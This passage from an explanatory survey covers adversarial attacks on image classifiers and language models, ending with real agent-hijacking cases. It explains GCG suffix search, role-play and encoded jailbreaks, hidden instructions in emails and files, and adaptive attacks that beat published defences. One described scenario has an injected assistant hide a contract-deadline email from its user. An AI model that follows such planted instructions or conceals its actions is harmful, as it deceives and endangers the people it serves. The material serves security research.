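On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used a network with a billion parameters and more than a billion pictures from the web. In a smaller experiment, they enlarged the dataset from about 1 million pictures to 13 million while keeping the network and the length of training the same. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 54.7 to 56.1 per cent, so more varied data helped even without longer training. The gains were larger when they also enlarged the network and trained it for longer.

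### Would more computation be enough?

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss. For generated pictures as good as real ones, it becomes

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. The formula predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90 per cent. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available at the time.

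To find out why accuracy might have a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered versions and got about 64 per cent right on average. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the other test pictures, the team estimated human accuracy at 90.5 per cent, very close to the predicted limit.

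They judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The attack had apparently turned one object into another, so the network's answer was arguably right. When the 727 pictures were excluded, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

The agreement between the two estimates is some evidence for them, but both are rough. The formula extrapolates from training runs of about $10^{21}$ operations to one a billion times larger, and it covers only one family of networks. The human estimate comes from three researchers looking at tiny pictures that had been altered to fool the network rather than people. Even so, a score of 100 per cent on this test is probably unreachable. The network still has a lot of room to improve, since people did much better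 on the same pictures.

### The accuracy given up for robustness

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an ordinary network's. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust networks lost on average.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
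|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and sometimes more data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the networks Bunzel found no published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one instead. Among exact matches alone, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a more direct comparison, having trained the same three designs on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered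 clean accuracy by about 10 points.

The most robust ImageNet network on the leaderboard misclassifies 21 of every 100 unaltered pictures, compared with 9 for the best ordinary network. This loss of accuracy affects anyone who uses the network, even if no one attacks it.

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6 per cent clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues' network scores 83.9 per cent, above the median of 82.6 per cent for ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison. But it was trained on far more data than most, and an ordinary network trained on the same data would probably have scored higher still.

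### Scaling up ordinary training

Larger datasets also help networks without adversarial training, but only with some kinds of altered pictures. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They covered pictures with coloured geometric patterns, added objects to them, or used blurred, noisy or artistic versions. These attacks had no perturbation budget and didn't use the model's gradient.

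With $x$ for the number of training pictures, the average attack success rate in per cent was roughly

$$55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x.$$

Ten times as much training data went with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate. An 18,000-fold increase, from the smallest dataset to the largest, lowers the predicted rate only from about 36 to 23 per cent. Ten times as many parameters went with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have larger datasets, so these two simple trends partly measure the same thing. Data quality seemed to matter as well. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent and came close to or beat models trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

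These results don't show that ordinary training on more data protects against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a network is weak but can't prove that it is robust. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, provides such a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put it into its standard form in 2019. The method adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, uses an ordinary network to classify many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer.

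Suppose the network gives class $A$ to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up class to a share $p_B$. If an attacker moves the picture a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the shares can change. The worst case is a network whose classes have flat borders at right angles to the attacker's direction. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the shares then become

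$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma\big).$$

Class $A$ keeps its lead until the two are equal, which happens at the certified radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

No change shorter than $R$ can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius $R$ is $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33)$, or about 1.16.

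This radius limits the straight-line length of the change, so the amount each value can change depends on how the attacker spreads the change out. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, a radius of 1.16 allows only $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$ per value, or about 0.8 of a brightness step. An attack that moves every value by 4/255 has a length of 6.1, so this certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate does cover an attack that changes a single value from 0 to 1, its full range, because that change has a length of 1.

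More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same shares of the vote, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 brightness steps, so developers have to train the network on noisy pictures. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

The developer estimates these shares from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The number of copies also limits the radius. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, the developer can be 99.9 per cent sure that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius would be 1.91, but the developer would have to run the network 100,000 times for each certified answer. The guarantee also requires truly random noise, so Dahiya,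 Shumailov and Anderson could undermine it by tampering with the random number generator.

### What fixed budgets leave out

Training a network to resist small changes to every pixel may not protect it against large changes to a few. Wang and colleagues trained their best ImageNet network only against changes of up to 4/255 per value, and its robust accuracy against such changes was 71.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent when they instead limited the sum of all the changes to 75. That total is far below the 2,360 or so that comes from changing every value by 4/255, but the attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels. When the limit was a straight-line (Euclidean) length of 2, robust accuracy was 70.4 per cent.

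Printed patches are further outside the usual budgets. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, but if it changes every value it covers by half the brightness range, the total length of the change is about 43, compared with the certified radius of 1.16. Rotating a picture slightly can also change many values by more than the budget, because every sharp edge moves to different pixels. Changes of colour can exceed the budget too, while leaving the object easy to recognise. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifts in hue and saturation cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10 per cent.

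Developers can train networks against these changes too, but the protection may be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks on pictures covered with coloured geometric patterns. The retraining also protected the networks against patterns of other shapes, but not against patterns in other colours.

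## How do adversarial inputs work against language models?

Attackers usually want an image classifier to give a wrong label, but they usually want a language model to write or do something that its developer or user would not allow, such as explaining how to commit a crime or sending private files to a stranger. When the user does this, researchers call it a jailbreak, or sometimes a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Unlike backdoor triggers, these attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with.

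### Tokens instead of pixels

An attacker can change a pixel value in an image by a tiny amount, but in text can only swap one whole token for another. The gradient may give a useful direction for changing a token's embedding, but a step in that direction usually doesn't land on the embedding of another token.

Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while replacing most of its words with synonyms may barely affect it. The attacker rarely needs the change to be small anyway, because nobody compares the prompt with an original. Robust accuracy within a perturbation budget therefore has no direct counterpart for text. The attacker's practical limits are the number of attempts, the available computation, any filters, and the places where they can insert text.

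### Searching for an adversarial suffix

In 2023, Andy Zou and others published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that uses gradients to choose tokens. The attacker takes a request $q$ that the model would refuse and adds a suffix $s$, a short run of tokens. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement $a$:

$$\min_{s}\; -\log P_\theta(a \mid q, s).$$

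A model that has begun by agreeing is less likely to go on to refuse. Trying every suffix is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. But the model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, replacing the current token $s_i$ with token $v$ changes the loss by roughly

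$$g_i \cdot (e_v - e_{s_i}),$$

where $e_v$ and $e_{s_i}$ are the two tokens' vectors. This estimate is unreliable because swapping a token is a large jump, so the attacker uses it only to draw up a shortlist. In the version tested by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, each step shortlists 256 replacements for every position, tries 128 of them on the model and keeps the best.

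The search for an adversarial suffix is slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the original method took 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token suffix. They still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

GCG attracted attention because some of the suffixes that Zou's group optimised on open models also worked on the commercial chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred from the open model Vicuna succeeded on GPT-4 65.1 per cent of the time.

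Ehghaghi and colleagues got a much lower success rate, 15 per cent of harmful requests, when they transferred suffixes to Qwen3-8B, a newer open model. The rate levelled off as the search continued. However, the search ran for only ten steps and tried about 200 times fewer candidates than the original method, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

Suffixes from GCG, the 2023 attack, usually look like gibberish, so a filter that measures perplexity can catch them. Newer methods search for readable text, which such a filter would be much less likely to stop. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, also accepted any reply with the intended meaning rather than one exact opening phrase, which gives the search many more ways to succeed. They report an average success rate of 99.71 per cent on 26 open models.

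### Persuasive rewording

Many jailbreaks work without computing gradients. The attacker presents the request as fiction, gives the model a character to play, claims special authority or encodes the request. These methods exploit the conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse harmful ones. Encoded requests also exploit a gap in safety training, since a model may be able to decode an encoding that its refusal training hardly covered.

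Niloy and Rahaman tried five approaches on seven small open models, with 50 prompts for each approach. They counted an attempt as successful if another model rated the reply at least partly harmful. Plain requests succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time, role-play 14.0 per cent, hypothetical or fictional framing 53.4 per cent, and coded or disguised text 62.3 per cent. The judge model classified only 7.1 per cent of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful, and nobody had properly checked its ratings against human ones.

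An attacker can also automate the rewording. In a method called PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, then repeatedly revises it based on the target's reply and a judge's assessment of that reply. The attacker needs no access to the target's weights.

### Pictures given to a language model

Many language models also accept pictures, and a picture gives the attacker continuous values to adjust. Instead of raising the loss on a label, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to picture $x$ that makes a chosen reply more likely:

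$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \log P_\theta(a \mid x + \delta,\, q).$$

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, also works on language models that accept images. It doesn't need the shortlists of candidate tokens and trial swaps that text attacks require. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and others found that altered images could easily make the multimodal models of the time produce harmful text, while the text attacks then available often failed on aligned models.

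Pictures optimised to jailbreak one model seem to transfer poorly to others. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and others tested more than 40 open models and found it extremely difficult to make a picture that would jailbreak a model it had not been optimised on. An attacker without the target's weights may do better to put readable instructions in the picture, which requires no gradients.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

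A language model agent receives the user's request and any emails, web pages, files and tool outputs as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which parts come from the user, but the model has to learn to treat the other parts as information, not instructions. If it fails to do so, anyone who can add text to those sources can give the agent instructions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent.

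The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single query per scenario produced violations in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, violations occurred in close to 100 per cent of scenarios for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder competition on the same platform. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Hidden instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

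Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. In total, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82 per cent, followed by agents that operated a computer through screenshots (3.13 per cent) and coding agents (2.51 per cent). The attacks on screenshot-based agents used content placed on web pages, so they don't measure the danger from altered pixels.

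Attacks that succeeded against a robust model tended to work on other models too. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, with only small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that the models share weaknesses in how they learn to follow instructions.

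The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message, so an attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which had already broken many defences for image classifiers.

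The automated attacks all followed the same loop: propose prompts, score the results, and use the best ones to improve the next proposals. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write the attacks. Another kept a population of prompts and had a language model suggest variations on the most successful. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

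| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
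| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |

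MetaSecAlign let through only 2 per cent of attacks on a fixed benchmark but failed against new ones, as had image classifiers trained on ready-made adversarial examples. Generating new attacks at every training update made the classifiers robust. This is much harder for text, because finding a single adversarial suffix can take hundreds of thousands of queries, while an image attack takes perhaps ten steps.

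The attackers had plenty of computation, and the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Few real attackers would get that much feedback. But people with only limited information also beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The participants together succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against people, the reverse of what researchers found with images.

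### What developers reported in 2026

The companies' own tests show clear improvement. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and reports in its system card that the gains extend to longer tasks.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks using hidden instructions had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against coding agents running Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against those running Claude Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview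 across all the company's tests of attacks on agents.

How often attacks succeed still depends heavily on what the agent does. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, but when the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, with few failures in direct chat and more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

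Comparing figures across system cards is risky. On coding, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 per cent, where lower is better. The newer model could be worse, but a harder test could equally explain the difference.

### Judges that mistake harmless answers for harmful ones

Deciding whether a long reply is harmful takes more judgement than checking an image classifier's answer against a label, and researchers usually leave it to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares four such judges with 6,642 human ratings of replies from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. One judge was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent on those of a larger Gemma model.

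The human raters saw only replies that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the judges' accuracy over all replies would be higher. But researchers count flagged replies as successful attacks, so errors in judging them directly affect the published success rates. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

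In one comparison, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. Suppose that the model refuses every time but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%,$$

so the attack would appear to work almost always. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they nearly all agreed and were still wrong. Collecting several flagged replies before declaring success helps more.

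Developers also have difficulty judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded. When GPT-5.2's instant version did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline. People can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the others contained only general, publicly available information.

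### Unequal budgets

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, 200 attempts would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier than others, so a single average can't show whether a model is slightly weak everywhere or very weak in a few places. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, they would have succeeded in about 80 per cent of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 35 per cent.

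Papers also count attempts differently. The 62,000 successes in the 2025 competition were about 3.4 per cent of all attempts, but the organisers reported an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of user sessions.

Attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed measuring attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations to succeed on half of the harmful requests, while a set of ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. After ten steps, the templates had succeeded on 94 per cent of requests and GCG on 73 per cent, although GCG might have caught up in a longer search.

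### Rankings that change with the measure

Niloy and Rahaman scored the same replies in three ways. A simple program counted a reply as a success unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. The judge model separated partly harmful replies from fully harmful ones.

| Model | No refusal phrase found | At least partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
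| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model by the first measure, the second most robust by the next and the most robust by the last. The rankings differed partly because the program recognised refusals written with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks.

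Dziemian and colleagues' results also changed with the measure, without any such bug. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5 per cent of live attempts, and in 45 per cent of replays of attacks that had already worked on some model. The replayed attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53 per cent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent). To count as a success, an attack also had to hide the harmful action from the user. Gemini carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but roughly half of those failed this test. The 16 per cent figure is the relevant one for someone who cares only about whether the agent can do damage.

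The choice of attack can also change which of two models looks more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training cut PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 per cent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 per cent, probably because it used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's token strings.

### Have scale, reasoning or extra classifiers helped?

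Larger models are somewhat harder to attack, but size is a poor predictor of robustness. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the computation GCG needed to reach 50 per cent success rose 20-fold. Most of that increase came from running a model about 15 times larger, as GCG needed only slightly more steps. The computation needed for the templates rose 2.8-fold, and their success rate after ten attempts fell only from 99 to 94 per cent.

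Among the 13 models in the 2026 competition, those with better scores on a hard science test were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak ($r = -0.31$) and could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3 per cent for Haiku, the smallest model, to 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general capability, which fits OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6 Astra's improvement.

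There is less evidence that reasoning time makes models more robust. Attacks replayed against Kimi K2 succeeded 35 per cent of the time without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. The benefit may be larger, because people had developed some of these attacks against the reasoning version. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

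Extra classifiers reduce the success rate of attacks, but not to near zero. After 200 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards lowered the share of successful attacks on its graphical interface from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. Newer systems use more elaborate layers of safeguards. Claude Fable 5 first screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and then applies a second classifier, according to SC Media.

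Layers of defence help most when they fail on different inputs. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that pass both, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several detectors used together. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop less skilled attackers.

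## What do these weaknesses mean for systems in use?

Researchers usually measure an attack's success rate on a single model, after deciding what access the attacker has. Whether anyone attacks a deployed system also depends on cost and reward. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $s$ and earns the attacker $g$ when it succeeds, it pays when

$$s\,g > c.$$

Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition succeeded in 0.5 per cent of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If hiding instructions in an email costs one cent, an attacker with that success rate would profit on average when a success is worth more than two dollars. A sticker designed for one road sign costs far more, and it's hard to see how anyone would make money from it.

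| | Vehicle's vision system | Malware or content filter | Coding agent with shell access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can alter signs or the road, but usually can't see inside the model | Writes the whole file or message, and can often test it on a copy of the product | Can put text in a web page, package or file that the agent may read |
| Cost | A visit to the site, materials and the risk of arrest | Low, because software can produce many variants | Close to zero per attempt |
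| Gain | Little or no money | Proceeds of fraud, ransom or spam | Passwords, source code or control of a machine |
| Likely harm | A crash at one place | A malicious file or message reaches its target, where other defences may still stop it | Damage to anything the developer's account can reach, and possibly to users of the software |
| Best evidence | Tests on production cars | Tests on products in service | Demonstrations, and a planted file on a customer's machine |

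### Stickers, tape and production cars

A perturbation computed for a digital picture often stops working when the picture is photographed. In a 2024 talk, Hammel showed an altered picture of a speed-limit sign that a classifier labelled "stop" with 97.6 per cent confidence. The attack failed on a smartphone photo of the same picture. Visible stickers and tape are more reliable, and researchers have used them to cause errors in real cars.

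In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on the road surface at a test site, and a Tesla that was steering itself moved into the lane for oncoming traffic. In 2020, researchers at McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up until the driver braked. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that a person could have misread the sign too. Newer versions of the system did not make the mistake.

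These tests show that an attack can affect how a car drives, but success on one car is only weak evidence that the attack will work on others. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and others tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall they succeeded much less often than expected from the original papers. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they have read it, so a single correct reading can defeat an attempt to hide the sign.

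Eykholt's stickers fooled a classifier in 84.8 per cent of video frames. If frames were independent and a car that remembered its readings needed only one correct one in 30, the attack would succeed $0.848^{30}$ of the time, or about 0.7 per cent. Real frames are far from independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the true figure would be higher. Memory can also help an attacker, because the car may remember a fake sign.

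Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This is easier than making an adversarial example because it requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing signs whether or not its classifier is robust. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that carmakers should accept a classifier that makes more mistakes on ordinary signs in exchange for resisting tiny perturbations.

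### Malware and spam filters

People attack filters every day to make money, but they have no reason to keep their changes small. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working, and a spammer can design an image from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Even people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it.

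In 2019, the security firm Skylight found that the antivirus product Cylance gave a favourable score to files containing certain strings from a video game. Adding those strings to the end of malicious programs was a crude change, but it got nearly 90 per cent of a sample of 384 past the product's machine-learning model. The researchers had studied how the product worked, but they didn't need gradients, and anybody could have reused the strings once they were found.

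Gradients can help too, at least when the attacker has a copy of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack on Gmail, which uses a neural network to identify an attachment's file type and choose a suitable malware detector. Google has released a version of this network, which attackers can use as a surrogate. The researchers fooled the network 90 per cent of the time by changing 13 bytes, and they sent malware through Gmail because it went to the wrong detector. Google then deployed a more robust network. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20 per cent of the time.

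This is stronger evidence of practical danger than an attack on an isolated classifier, because the attack worked against the whole system. The researchers used a version of greedy coordinate gradient, the method behind adversarial suffixes for language models. They note that a real attacker could run a similar search without computing gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

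In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

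This evidence has two gaps. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" verdict, so it would not have been among the uncertain pages. And the incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, which is unlikely to happen if an attack looks like an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't prove the claim in their title.

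Facebook's spam defence has several layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep networks at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so an attacker can't easily tell what caused it. An attack's success rate against one of those networks is a poor measure of its chance of getting spam past all the layers.

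The number of queries can also be a misleading measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal might well prefer the faster method. Both teams also relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

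The sceptical case is strongest where outsiders can't test the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Attackers normally can't see such a system's gradients or send it queries, and the features it measures constrain each other, so many computed changes would not correspond to real traffic. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are not worthwhile for these systems. That conclusion doesn't apply to Gmail's file-type network, because anyone could study that network on their own computer.

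### When a wrong answer becomes a command

Language model agents weaken the sceptical argument, because the simple tactics that real attackers prefer also work on them. An attacker can write instructions in ordinary English and leave them where an agent will find them. When a classifier makes a mistake, another part of the system determines what happens next, but a coding agent with shell access can immediately run a mistaken command itself.

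Researchers demonstrated several such attacks in 2026. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security firm Tenet found a way to trick agents into running arbitrary code. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed how a clean-looking code repository could expose a Claude Code user to a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's machine. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text in a project-management service that could make an agent fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

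Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md for instructions about a project. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports a real case from October 2026, in which the firm Forever Security found a planted copy in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained an instruction to install a software package already known to be malicious. The firm says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file had got there. In the firm's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

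Somebody had apparently tried the attack outside a laboratory, but it did no harm, and the only account comes from a security vendor. A larger incident in August 2025 did cause harm. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The malware used any AI command-line tools it found on a developer's machine to search for passwords and keys, and the attackers obtained more than 2,000 secrets. The malware did not get in through the AI tools, and it could have searched without them because it was already running.

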